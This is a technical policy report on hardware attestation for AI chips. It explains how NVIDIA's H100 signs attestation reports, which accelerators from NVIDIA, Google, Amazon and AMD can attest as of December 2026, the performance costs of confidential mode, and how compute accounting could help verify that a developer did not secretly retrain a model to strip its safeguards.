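# AI chips that hardware attestation does not cover

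## What does hardware attestation prove, and whom is it meant to bind?

Hardware attestation lets a chip sign a statement identifying itself, its firmware (the built-in software that starts and manages it) and its security settings. With help from a suitable processor, the statement can also cover what other software the machine has loaded. Someone elsewhere can check the signature and decide whether to trust the machine. A bank's server, for instance, might reject a computer that fails the check. Researchers in AI governance have proposed using the technique for a harder task, giving outsiders evidence about how a company or government trains its AI models.

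Developers train their most capable models to refuse some requests, such as help with an illegal seizure of power. A company's leaders, or a government with access to the model, could secretly have a copy trained to stop refusing, for their own use. Hardly anyone outside would notice, because the public version would still refuse. Lawmakers, courts and other countries would like some evidence that this has not happened, but they currently have very little. In an essay calling for research on the subject, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, argues that outsiders cannot verify a developer's claims about training or safeguards without full access to the model. Even if a model passes a safety test, someone could change it afterward.

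Governments sometimes pressure AI developers. In February 2026 the Pentagon gave an ultimatum to Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly voiced ethical concerns about unchecked government use of AI (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*). A federal appeals court later upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company from military contracts (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). That dispute was public, but attestation is meant for cases where outsiders never hear of a dispute, or where the company and the government agree.

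An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI training and use, such as NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPU or Huawei's Ascend. Training a frontier model takes a great many accelerators; *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 NVIDIA H100s as an example. Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, copy it and train it further without the developer's permission or help.

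Safeguards are dispositions, mainly refusals, that the developer trains into the model. They are part of the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so anyone who can alter the weights can alter the safeguards. Developers routinely train finished models further, adjusting their weights with new examples to teach a new skill or add safeguards. The same kind of training can remove safeguards by using examples that teach the opposite behavior, and it takes a tiny fraction of the computing that made the model.

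The case for building a check into AI chips is that nobody can copy a chip the way they can copy a file. O'Gara and colleagues argue that data and algorithms spread freely, whereas high-end AI chips are physical objects that come from a few suppliers. In 2023, these chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced.

### One attestation, step by step

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the common vocabulary, which NVIDIA's scheme follows. The machine being checked is the attester, and its signed claims are the evidence. A verifier compares the evidence with known good answers, called reference values, and gives the result to a relying party, who acts on it. One organisation can fill several of these roles at once.

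*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed public account of attestation on an AI chip, NVIDIA's H100. NVIDIA documents little of the inner workings, so the researchers pieced the process together from patents, white papers and intercepted exchanges between the GPU and its driver software.

Attestation starts at the factory, where NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into fuses on each GPU. Nobody can change the key afterwards, and only a security processor inside the GPU can read it. NVIDIA also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA GPU. The key and the circuitry around it form the root of trust, which every later signature depends on and a verifier has to take as given.

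When the GPU starts, a process called secure boot ensures that it accepts only firmware signed by NVIDIA. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, gives three reasons why this isn't enough: signed firmware can still contain a security hole, NVIDIA may since have revoked it, and anyone who administers the host machine can change the GPU's security settings. So the GPU also takes measurements. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from a piece of code or a list of settings, and it changes if anyone alters the original. In the general scheme, each layer measures the next before handing over control. The permanent start-up code measures the loader, and the loader measures the operating system's core. A tampered layer cannot rewrite the fingerprint that the layer below has already taken.

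The GPU then derives another key, the attestation key, from its factory secret and some of the firmware measurements, and signs its reports with that key. The key therefore depends on which firmware the GPU started.

To stop a machine from replaying an old report, a verifier can send a fresh random number with its request for an attestation report and check that the signed reply contains the same number. On the H100, the verifier collects a chain of five certificates linking the attestation key to NVIDIA's root certificate. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver that supplied it, and asks an online NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the others. It then fetches the report, which contains a block identifying the driver and firmware versions and 64 records, each with the hash of some piece of firmware or configuration. The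 verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed list of correct hashes for those versions and compares them with the hashes in the report. If any hash does not match, the GPU fails attestation.

NVIDIA burns the key into the chip, signs the certificates, runs the revocation service and publishes the reference values. A verifier who distrusts NVIDIA therefore has no independent source to check against.

### What the GPU reports and what the host reports

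The report covers the GPU's identity, firmware and security settings, but does not identify a model, dataset or training program. Evidence about those has to come from elsewhere in the server, because an ordinary processor, called the host, loads the programs and sends the GPU its data.

Recent Intel and AMD server processors can set aside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that keeps code and data from the machine's administrator and can attest to what it runs. In practice, the TEE is a confidential virtual machine, a computer within the computer whose memory the processor encrypts. Gu and colleagues stress that NVIDIA's corresponding GPU setting, confidential computing (CC) mode, cannot operate without a TEE on the host. The host's report is the one that can cover software. In the layered scheme that Birkholz and colleagues describe, the operating system's core can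 in turn measure an application, which could add a fingerprint of a training program to the evidence.

The two reports come from separate systems. Intel says this is difficult for customers, who have to gather evidence from two attestation services, and it offers a combined service with NVIDIA for its Xeon processors and the H100. Together, the reports can support roughly this claim: a genuine H100 with approved firmware, in confidential mode, is working with a genuine Intel processor that has loaded exactly this software.

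How much attestation reveals about safeguards depends on the software being attested. A fingerprint of training code alone reveals very little, because the program that teaches a model to refuse will also teach it to comply if given different examples. The verifier would also need to know which weights went in, which data the program used and which weights came out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) outlines certificates in which the operator declares whether a job is training or use and where in memory the weights and data will sit. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing an extra processor in with each AI chip to issue receipts for every computation, including hashes of the training data. They think such records could in principle show that a model was trained to follow a particular written set of principles,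 but they call doing this in practice an open problem, especially if the developer's secrets must be protected.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates attestation of AI workloads for governance as still needing research and development. It gives the lack of multi-GPU support in confidential computing as the central limitation. That looks out of date, because *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes modes for assigning multiple GPUs to a protected virtual machine on both chip generations. Supporting the GPUs of one virtual machine is still far from supporting the thousands in a frontier training run.

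### Who is under examination

NVIDIA built confidential computing for customers who process sensitive data on machines that other people run. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the aim as protecting users' data from the owners and operators of the system. The customer chooses the software, wants the attestation to be accurate, and worries that a cloud administrator might look at the data.

In governance, by contrast, the party under suspicion owns the machines, chooses the software and holds the weights. It can train away a model's safeguards without breaking into a protected environment, because it can load any program it likes or leave the protection off. Attestation alone does not prevent this. It can deny the party a valid report for work the party did not do, but that matters only if someone expects the report.

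An owner also has more time alone with the hardware than a cloud administrator would normally risk. The threat model that Gu and colleagues describe leaves out sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe its internal connections, on the grounds that they are difficult and likely to ruin the chip. That seems reasonable for a cloud business, but it is less reassuring when the owner is a state, or a company with chips to spare. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that the adversaries are well-resourced states, and warns that anyone who extracted a chip's private key could fake its location reports. Petrie and colleagues propose that future hardware include a tamper-proof enclosure that wipes the key if someone tries to open it.

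Researchers disagree, or at least differ in emphasis, about who should do the checking. O'Gara and colleagues want oversight of the few companies at the frontier and favour government bodies as verifiers, because commercial pressure is less likely to sway them. That works against a reckless company, but it works badly when the government itself wants the safeguards removed. Petrie and colleagues write with rival states in mind and would let a quorum of them set the rules for the chips. The cryptography is much the same whoever requests the report, so the choice of verifier is political.

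### Proving that nothing else ran

If the key is safe, the measurements match, and the software and data are what the company declared, the verifier knows what one chip was doing. It still knows nothing about the chip in the next rack, however many valid reports it receives from other chips.

IFP compares hardware verification to the odometer, which let sellers of used cars prove how far a car had gone. An odometer reading is good evidence about the car it sits in, but it doesn't show whether the owner has also been driving another one. Similarly, the right attestation reports can support a developer's claim that it trained a model with safeguards in place, because that claim is about one job. To show that nobody there trained a copy without the safeguards, the developer would need evidence about every job on every chip that could have done the work.

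Petrie and colleagues describe how to support a negative claim of this kind, under the name of compute accounting. The operator produces verified receipts for all of its workloads, shows that none of them contributed to the forbidden one, and shows that together they add up to the full capacity of its data centres. Scher and Thiergart's version has the same logic: locate the chips, verify a register of what they did, then show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. (A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour.) In symbols, take *N* chips over a period of *T* hours, and let *A* be the chip-hours that verified records account for. What remains unexplained is

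*U* = *N* × *T* − *A*

and the accounts rule out a forbidden job that needs *V* chip-hours only if *U* is smaller than *V*.

Attestation cannot supply *N*, because each report covers only the chip that signed it, and the reports do not show whether other chips are missing. Somebody has to count the chips by other means. *V* depends on what the rule forbids. It is very large for a ban on training enormous new models, so the accounting can be fairly loose, but a ban on removing safeguards from an existing model has a small *V* and needs tight accounting.

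The unexplained hours can still be harmful when spread over many sites. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to let separate data centres work together on one run, and conclude that monitors may have to watch even relatively small data centres.

An attestation report describes a chip's state when the chip signed it. An H100 can change mode at its next reset, so a good report from Monday does not cover Thursday. The lack of a report does not show that a chip was off, either. The processor that Petrie and colleagues propose would be able to certify that its chip had been idle. Without something like that, a verifier cannot tell an idle chip from a busy one that nobody has asked for a report.

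### When a chip counts as covered

An accelerator can be attested only if it was manufactured with a suitable key and circuitry, which some products lack. For the evidence to cover software too, the host processor must have a TEE. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation* documentation, attestation requires an H100 or later GPU in a version that supports confidential computing, a matching driver, and a confidential virtual machine.

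The owner must also turn on confidential mode. A GPU that supports the mode can still train models with it off.

Someone also has to check the attestation reports. In the process that Gu and colleagues trace, the verifier runs inside the customer's own virtual machine, so a company could attest every chip it owns without an outsider learning anything. For governance, a verifier that the company does not control has to request the reports, compare them with the reference values and notice when one fails to arrive.

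Accelerators that meet all three conditions are covered hardware. Those that fail any one of them are uncovered, however modern they are.

Suppose a company owns 10,200 accelerators and attests 10,000 of them continuously for a 30-day month. Every report is valid, and the company can truthfully say that 98% of its chips are covered. The other 200 still provide 144,000 chip-hours that nobody has accounted for. That is very little compared with a frontier training run, since the 200 chips would need about 500 days to do what 100,000 such chips do in one day. But training a model to remove its safeguards takes far less compute, so a verifier concerned about that needs to ask about the 200 chips. It could not learn that they exist from the 10,000 reports alone, and would have to rely on sales records, an inspector's count or a whistleblower.

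## Which AI chips can attest, and which cannot?

Whether an accelerator can attest depends on its maker, its age and the server it sits in. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have had the necessary hardware since the H100, although some are paired with a host processor that limits what the evidence can cover. NVIDIA's older GPUs and its consumer cards are not covered. AI chips from Google, Amazon and AMD offer much less attestation than the H100.

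Chip makers use the words "attestation" and "confidential computing" for several different abilities. The simplest is a chip's ability to prove its identity, which someone else can check against the maker's certificate. NVIDIA supplies these certificates through a public web service called Device Identity Services. A checkable identity would help a regulator keep a register of chips, but it does not show what a chip is doing.

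A GPU with a full trusted execution environment (TEE) can also show that its protections are on. Combined with a report from the host, this can be evidence about a particular job. NVIDIA cautions that the feature does not certify a workload by itself and that customers have to check the whole system around it.

Large AI models rarely fit on one GPU, so a verifier will usually also want attestation across a group of linked GPUs. The evidence has to cover every GPU and the switches that join them. Encrypting the links also matters, because otherwise someone with access to the machine could read or alter the traffic between chips.

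### NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with its Hopper generation, as Nertney and Mandakolathur explain. The first Hopper chip was the H100, which came after the V100 (2017) and the A100 (2020). NVIDIA offered a limited preview on the A100 before the H100, but its current lists of supported hardware begin with Hopper, so a verifier should not count on any A100 to attest. Software updates are unlikely to change this, since a new driver cannot give a chip a factory key it lacks.

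*Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, an early 2026 survey of accelerator support by the Substack writer elsiejang1, reports that NVIDIA's confidential computing feature began with a single customer's request. NVIDIA started the research around 2019, shipped the feature for the H100 in July 2023 and made it generally available in 2024. H100s had been on sale since 2022, so the first buyers had to wait to use it.

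Release notes from NVIDIA (2025) list the minimum firmware that each Hopper model needs for confidential mode. They cover the H100 and H200, as well as the H800 and H20, which NVIDIA made for the Chinese market to stay within US export limits. NVIDIA therefore kept confidential mode when it cut these chips' performance. An H20 in a Chinese data centre can produce the same sort of attestation report as an H100 in Texas, if its owner sets it up to do so and agrees to share the report.

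Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, also has the feature. The same release notes, from August 2025, list support for the B200 and add support for the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, a less expensive card for ordinary servers. The RTX PRO 6000 encrypts the data its GPU sends to the separate memory chips on the card. The H100 does not encrypt its memory in use, as elsiejang1 notes, and relies on access controls to keep intruders out. That difference would matter to a verifier who worries about an owner with laboratory equipment.

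By July 2026 NVIDIA also supported the B300, an upgraded Blackwell chip. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports tests of a B300 server running a large open-weights model, Qwen 3.5, with confidential mode on and off. Confidential mode reduced the server's output by 1% to 7.5%, depending on how many requests arrived at once and how long they were. The tests measured the slowdown when using a model. Training makes different demands, so these figures should not be applied to training runs.

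### Consumer cards and small computers

None of NVIDIA's lists of supported hardware includes a GeForce card, the kind sold for gaming PCs. The reason is probably more commercial than technical. The RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition, which supports confidential mode, has the same basic chip design (GB202) and type of memory as the GeForce RTX 5090. The GeForce card could probably support confidential mode too, although NVIDIA may leave out or disable a necessary part.

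Lack of demand is the more obvious obstacle. Someone with a gaming PC is usually its owner, user and administrator, so there is nobody for confidential mode to keep out. A government might still want gaming cards to attest, since they can do some AI training, but the people who buy them have little reason to ask NVIDIA for attestation.

Jetson modules, NVIDIA's small computers for robots and other devices, are missing from the lists too. So is the DGX Spark, a desktop machine for AI developers, even though it has a Blackwell GPU. A user who had read that Blackwell supports confidential computing asked on NVIDIA's developer forum whether the DGX Spark does, in the thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, and was told that it does not. A chip's generation is therefore only a rough guide to whether it can attest, and a verifier would need the exact product name.

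### Why the host processor matters

The host controls a GPU through a program called the driver, which in confidential mode runs inside the confidential virtual machine.

The driver encrypts the data before it leaves the virtual machine and places it in a holding area called a bounce buffer. The GPU reads it from there and decrypts it. An administrator who looks in the buffer sees only encrypted data. If the host had no TEE, the administrator could read the data before the driver encrypted it, or swap in a different program. The GPU could still be genuine and run approved firmware, but no one could verify the instructions it had received.

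The same GPU can therefore be attestable in one server and not in another.

NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, a list for customers who run protected software containers, names two generations of AMD server processor (Milan and Genoa) and two of Intel's (Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids). Intel launched Emerald Rapids in December 2023, more than a year after H100s went on sale. An H100 server with an earlier Intel processor is not on the list, and its owner might have to replace the host to run protected containers on its GPUs.

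The list also includes the condition that the owner must switch every GPU in the server to confidential mode and assign all of them to one protected virtual machine. A company therefore could not keep six GPUs attested and quietly use the other two in the same server for something else, at least not in a configuration NVIDIA supports for this setup.

### The Grace problem

NVIDIA also makes a host processor, Grace, based on an Arm design. It pairs Grace with a Hopper GPU in the GH200, and with Blackwell GPUs in the GB200 and GB300. The largest of these systems, the NVL72, is a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 Grace processors. Frontier developers buy racks like this for their biggest jobs, so it matters whether Grace can act as a trusted host.

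NVIDIA's Grace CPU does not support Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), according to NVIDIA staff in the forum thread *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?* The CCA standard does for Arm processors what Intel's and AMD's technologies do for theirs. The staff said that NVIDIA had fixed the Grace design before Arm finished the standard, and had decided not to wait because it wanted to bring the processor to market quickly. If they are right, a Grace system cannot run a confidential virtual machine in the usual way.

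Other statements suggest the opposite. The DGX Spark user asked whether all chips that combine Grace and Blackwell, such as the GB200, lacked support, and was told that only the DGX Spark's own chip did. *Secure AI*, a sales page from the server maker Supermicro, presents the GB300 rack alongside the B300 server and advertises support for confidential virtual machines and containers. The B300 server can have an Intel host, so that claim may be true only of the server.

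In October 2026, NVIDIA announced a product called Confidential Bare Metal and extended confidential computing to Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks, according to Sina's Chinese news report *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). Google Cloud said it would support this on the GB300 racks it rents out.

"Bare metal" means that the customer rents an entire physical machine and runs its own operating system directly on it, without a virtual machine. The customer wants protection from the company that owns the building and the hardware, but does not need protection from its own staff. NVIDIA states that the customer's host software and administrators "remain trusted" in this arrangement.

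This probably explains how both sets of statements can be true. A confidential virtual machine needs a host processor that can protect the software from the machine's administrator, which Grace cannot do. Confidential Bare Metal trusts that administrator, so NVIDIA could support Grace Blackwell racks in October 2026 without changing the Grace processor. On this reading, GB200 and GB300 racks have a weaker form of confidential computing than an H100 with a recent Intel host. The announcement did not include the GH200, so it is safer to treat it as unsupported.

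The distinction matters a great deal for governance, though perhaps not much to a cloud customer. NVIDIA is offering Confidential Bare Metal to AI labs, which would operate and verify the machines themselves. The system trusts the tenant's administrators, and a lab that secretly removed a model's safeguards would be that tenant. An outside verifier might still learn that the GPUs are genuine and have their protections on. But to learn which program they ran, it would have to rely on a host the lab controls, where an administrator could load a different program after the check.

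### From one GPU to a rack

NVIDIA's first version of confidential computing covered one GPU per virtual machine, and GPUs in separate virtual machines could not exchange data directly. For models too large for one GPU, NVIDIA added a Hopper setting called Protected PCIe, which assigns eight GPUs and the four switches between them to a single virtual machine. The GPUs encrypt their traffic with the host but not with each other. NVIDIA supports this setting only on air-cooled servers with exactly eight GPUs, according to the August 2025 release notes.

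Blackwell chips have dedicated circuits for encrypting the links between GPUs, but the software to use them came later. In another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a customer reported that the links disappeared when they assigned eight GPUs to a confidential virtual machine. The customer was told that an upcoming release would fix this, and a user later confirmed that eight B200s were working with a newer driver. By July 2026 NVIDIA was advertising encrypted links among up to eight GPUs for both the B200 and the B300. The same chips lacked this ability a year earlier, so any list of chips that can attest needs a date.

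Frontier training runs have to link many such servers. Developers speed up the traffic between them with GPUDirect RDMA, which lets network cards move data in and out of GPU memory without passing it through the host. The August 2025 notes list it as incompatible with confidential mode. According to elsiejang1, Hopper does not support confidential computing for large-scale training, and Blackwell is only beginning to. A developer with a big cluster of H100s would therefore have had a good engineering reason to leave the mode off, and an outsider can infer little from that choice alone.

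Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's 2026 platform, raises the limit from a server to a rack. The Vera Rubin NVL72 contains 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera processors, and NVIDIA describes the GPUs, processors and links between them as one security domain. Vera is Arm-based, like Grace, but unlike Grace it is part of the protected system. NVIDIA will also sell Rubin GPUs in smaller servers. CRN Asia reported in *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* that these servers connect eight GPUs and use conventional processors of the type Intel and AMD make. Sina lists these servers among the systems that gained support in October.

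A rack that can attest as a unit would make a verifier's job much easier, but a training run on 100,000 GPUs would need about 1,390 such racks. The verifier would have to collect evidence from each rack and establish that they were all working on the same declared job, even though the network connecting them lies outside any one rack's security domain. A job that fits inside a single rack avoids this problem. Training that removes a model's safeguards can be that small, so Vera Rubin could in principle produce good evidence about it if the owner chose to run it there with the protections on.

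### Google, Amazon and AMD

Frontier developers do not depend on NVIDIA alone. Anthropic trains and runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs as well as NVIDIA's GPUs, and OpenAI announced deals with AMD and Broadcom in October 2025. elsiejang1 reviewed the public documentation and concluded that, as of early 2026, NVIDIA's GPUs appeared to be the only accelerators with confidential computing on the chip itself. The makers may have added features since then.

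Google's seventh-generation TPU has a root of trust and secure boot. Google also rents out confidential virtual machines that run on AMD or Intel hosts. Neither gives the TPU a protected environment of its own. A Google representative confirmed at an October 2025 workshop that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing, and suggested that Google might plan to add it if demand grew. Google DeepMind's 2024 safety framework had already included TPUs with this ability in its highest security level.

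If Google did add the feature, it would hold the root key as well as designing the chip, operating many of the data centres and developing Gemini. A customer who rents TPUs could reasonably accept Google's signature as evidence that the machine is sound. But an outsider who suspected Google of secretly retraining its own model would be asking Google to certify itself. NVIDIA's scheme also depends on trusting the chip's maker, but NVIDIA is usually not the developer being examined.

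Amazon offers more on the host side. Its Nitro system isolates customers from one another and lets a customer check that a machine has loaded trusted software before it releases the key to a model's weights. Amazon's Trainium accelerator has no equivalent of NVIDIA's confidential mode, according to elsiejang1, and Nitro's protected environments have traditionally run only on the CPU. An outsider could therefore learn something about the program a server started, if it trusts Amazon, but could not get independent attestation from the accelerator that did the training.

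AMD extends the protection of its server processors to its Instinct GPUs. The host's TEE and the GPU authenticate each other and set up an encrypted connection, after which the confidential virtual machine can treat the GPU as part of its trusted system. The host can check the GPU's identity, but the GPU has no secure area of its own, so its protection depends entirely on the host processor and the connection. Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs have described this kind of connection as a fallback for accelerators without a TEE, and warned that it may leak information through side channels, such as the timing of operations. Researchers have also demonstrated attacks on AMD's host TEE.

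An AMD system could therefore give an outside verifier a host report with some assurance about the attached GPU. That is more than a TPU or Trainium chip can provide, but less than a signed report from a GPU that protects its own memory.

Because of these differences, a developer could keep its most sensitive weights on NVIDIA hardware, but elsiejang1 points out that this gets harder as a company adds more kinds of chip. If a regulator required the kind of report an H100 can produce, even an honest developer would have to leave its TPUs and Trainium chips out of the evidence.

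### Capabilities by chip

The table is current as of December 2026. "Yes" means that the hardware can attest with a supported host and current software, whether or not its owner uses the feature. The years are approximate dates of first sale. The table omits Huawei's Ascend and other Chinese accelerators because what their attestation reports contain matters only once it is clear who would trust them.

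| Chip or system | Year | Can it attest? | To what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA V100, A100 | 2017, 2020 | No, apart from a limited A100 preview | Nothing a verifier can rely on | Nertney and Mandakolathur |
| NVIDIA H100, H200 | 2022, 2024 | Yes | GPU identity, firmware and settings; software through an Intel or AMD host; up to 8 GPUs, with unencrypted links | NVIDIA |
| NVIDIA H800, H20 (for China) | 2023, 2024 | Yes | The same as the H100 for a single GPU | NVIDIA |
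| NVIDIA GH200 | 2023 | No confirmed support | Grace host cannot run a standard confidential virtual machine | *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?* |
| NVIDIA HGX B200, B300 | 2024, 2025 | Yes | As for the H100, with encrypted links among up to 8 GPUs | NVIDIA |
| NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition | 2025 | Yes | One GPU at a time, plus software through the host | NVIDIA |
| NVIDIA GB200, GB300 racks | 2024, 2025 | Yes, through Confidential Bare Metal | GPU protections; evidence about software depends on a host that the tenant controls | Sina; NVIDIA |
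| NVIDIA HGX Rubin NVL8 | 2026 | Yes | A server of 8 GPUs with a conventional host | Sina |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | 2026 | Yes | A full rack of 72 GPUs, 36 processors and their links | NVIDIA |
| NVIDIA GeForce, Jetson | Various | No listed support | None | NVIDIA |
| NVIDIA DGX Spark | 2025 | No | None | *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10* |
| Google TPU v7 | 2025 | Host only | Software on the host; the TPU's own firmware checks are internal to Google | elsiejang1 |
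| Amazon Trainium | Various | Host only | Software on the host, on Amazon's authority | elsiejang1 |
| AMD Instinct | Various | Partly, through the host | Host software and an authenticated connection to the GPU | elsiejang1 |

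## What does a verifier learn when confidential mode is switched off?

A "yes" in that table means a chip can attest if its owner runs it with confidential mode on. Most owners probably leave the mode off, for ordinary engineering reasons. NVIDIA's newer chips can still sign a report with it off, but the report covers only the chip's identity and firmware, not the work the chip is doing. Older chips that support the mode, such as the H100, give a verifier nothing when it is off, at least through the tools NVIDIA offers.

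### The modes and who sets them

NVIDIA describes three settings for the H100. With confidential mode off, the GPU works normally, without the mode's protections. With it on, firewalls inside the GPU block access from outside the protected environment. The GPU also disables its performance counters, which engineers use to see how busy each part of the chip is, because an attacker could use them to infer information about the data. The third setting, DevTools, lets engineers tune their software. Programs run much as they would with confidential mode on, but the counters work and the protections are off.

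A verifier can tell the DevTools setting from full confidential mode. According to NVIDIA, the report clearly identifies a GPU in DevTools, and the GPU fails attestation. This failure could easily have an innocent explanation, since the setting is meant for tuning software.

For Protected PCIe, the Hopper setting that joins eight GPUs in one virtual machine, NVIDIA extended attestation to measure the configuration of the four switches as well as the GPUs. Google Cloud has separate report formats for a single GPU, for Protected PCIe and for the newer multi-GPU mode, so a verifier can see which arrangement a machine reports.

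Whoever administers the host machine can switch confidential mode on or off, either from the host or through the server's separate management controller. The change takes effect when the GPU resets and wipes its memory. In a large cluster, this may be a single policy choice. NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with Confidential Containers and Kata* describes a default, on or off, that the cluster's operator chooses for its GPUs.

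The signed report that Gu and colleagues describe includes the security settings, so a cloud customer can see when one is wrong and refuse to send any data. When a company runs its own jobs on its own machines, there is no separate customer to do this.

When confidential mode is fully on, a GPU accepts no work until its user marks it as ready. NVIDIA recommends attesting the GPU first, but the user decides whether to do so.

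### What a chip can sign with the mode off

In January 2026 NVIDIA still listed a confidential virtual machine as a requirement for its attestation software. NVIDIA has since added a second kind of attestation, which needs only a supported GPU and works without confidential mode.

According to NVIDIA, this evidence contains a signed report with firmware measurements, the certificates needed to check the signature, the chip's architecture and version, and protection against replaying an old report. NVIDIA does not list the confidential-mode setting, but a report may well reveal it, since the H100 reports that Gu and colleagues studied include security settings.

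The main use so far is fleet management. NVIDIA offers data-centre customers a free monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence, in which a small program on each server collects the evidence and sends it to NVIDIA for checking. The owner sees a pass or fail for each GPU, daily or on demand. The service can attest Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, but it can only monitor Hopper GPUs. NVIDIA's *RPM Installation*, the program's installation instructions, confirms that this attestation is for systems with confidential mode off.

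An H100 already has a factory key, so the obstacle to signing a report with confidential mode off may be Hopper's firmware, or NVIDIA may have decided not to support it. Either way, many capable chips have no supported way to sign such a report.

The newer reports could help a regulator notice when a registered chip disappears, but they still cannot show which program or data a chip is using.

Suppose a company has 10,000 Blackwell GPUs, all with confidential mode off, and each passes an identity check every day. An outside verifier who received the results would know that at least 10,000 genuine chips exist, but not what those chips did during their 240,000 chip-hours each day. In the accounting formula from earlier, these chips add to *N*, the number of chips, but not to *A*, the hours that verified records account for.

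### The cost of using a model

For a company that serves a model to customers, the performance loss from confidential mode can now be small. In the B300 test, NVIDIA measured a loss of 1% to 7.5% on a model with 397 billion parameters, with the largest loss when 128 short requests arrived at once. But the test included recent changes to the serving software, and without such changes the loss can be much larger.

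Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same jobs on a server of eight B200s with confidential mode on and off. Well-configured systems produced about 1% to 3% less output with it on. A small model on a single GPU with standard software produced 34% to 39% less. The GPU normally starts its next step while it sends the last piece of text back to the host, but in confidential mode it had to wait for each transfer to finish, which left it idle for longer. A software fix that stopped the transfer from holding up the GPU cut the loss to under 1% in a test of another model.

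Both researchers work at Confidential.ai, which presumably has an interest in showing that the mode is practical. Their results broadly match NVIDIA's, though NVIDIA has the same interest. An operator who tries the mode with unmodified software could still lose a third of the output, and might reasonably switch it off again.

### The cost of training

Training is harder because the GPUs have to exchange far more data. Asad and Grunseid measured these times for one training step on eight B200s:

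| Model and arithmetic | Mode off | Mode on | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text. In all three cases, the researchers attribute the extra time to encrypting traffic between the GPUs. The calculations inside each GPU were no slower. They conclude that software can't remove most of this delay, although the choice of arithmetic clearly matters.

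Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported much larger slowdowns for Hopper in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. In their tests, training on four GPUs with full encryption took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL, an older language model.

They studied a common method in which every GPU holds a copy of the model and works on different examples. The GPUs then combine their proposed changes to the weights, passing pieces around a ring. With *n* GPUs, each round of combining takes 2(*n* − 1) steps, and at each step a GPU has to encrypt what it sends and decrypt what it receives. If one training step needs *k* rounds, the number of these operations for each GPU is

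*C* = 4*k*(*n* − 1)

On four GPUs, GPT-2 XL needed 142 rounds per training step, or 1,704 operations. A small image model needed five rounds, or 60 operations. Sending the changes in fewer, larger bundles greatly reduced the slowdown, but GPT-2 XL still took about three times as long as it did without encryption.

These figures are a poor guide to what Hopper owners faced. NVIDIA had not released a driver for this kind of encrypted training, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption programs to imitate one. They checked the imitation against a real H100 in confidential mode, but only for training on a single GPU. Protected PCIe, the multi-GPU mode that NVIDIA released for Hopper, leaves the links between GPUs unencrypted and so avoids most of this slowdown. Blackwell encrypts the links with dedicated circuits, which probably explains much of the difference between a 41-fold slowdown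 and one of 10% to 13%.

Even at the Blackwell figure of 11% to 13% longer training, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would lose the output of roughly 10,000 to 11,500 of them. The true loss could be higher, because Asad and Grunseid tested only one server. In confidential mode, data going to another server has to detour through both hosts, and transfers between a host and its GPU were 15 to 19 times slower with the mode on. An emerging standard called TDISP could remove the detour, but it needs hardware and driver support that their system did not yet have.

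The same percentage slowdown hardly matters for a small job, since a one-day training job that takes 13% longer finishes only about three hours late. A rule that required confidential mode only for further training of finished models would therefore cause much less delay than a rule for all training, but a verifier would then need some way to know what the chips running without it were doing.

### Lost tools and extra work

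Confidential mode takes away some of the tools that engineers on large training runs constantly use to find wasted time. Asad and Grunseid could not trace individual GPU programs with NVIDIA's profiler, and one standard timer could return negative durations. These restrictions are deliberate, since precise timings can leak information about protected data. In August 2025, NVIDIA did not support its profiling tools in Protected PCIe mode.

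The mode also takes work to set up. The operator needs a suitable host processor and the right combination of firmware, operating system and driver. The software company Red Hat (2026) notes that the operator also has to attest the GPU before using it. Some programs need changes too, because several standard functions for moving data do not work in the mode.

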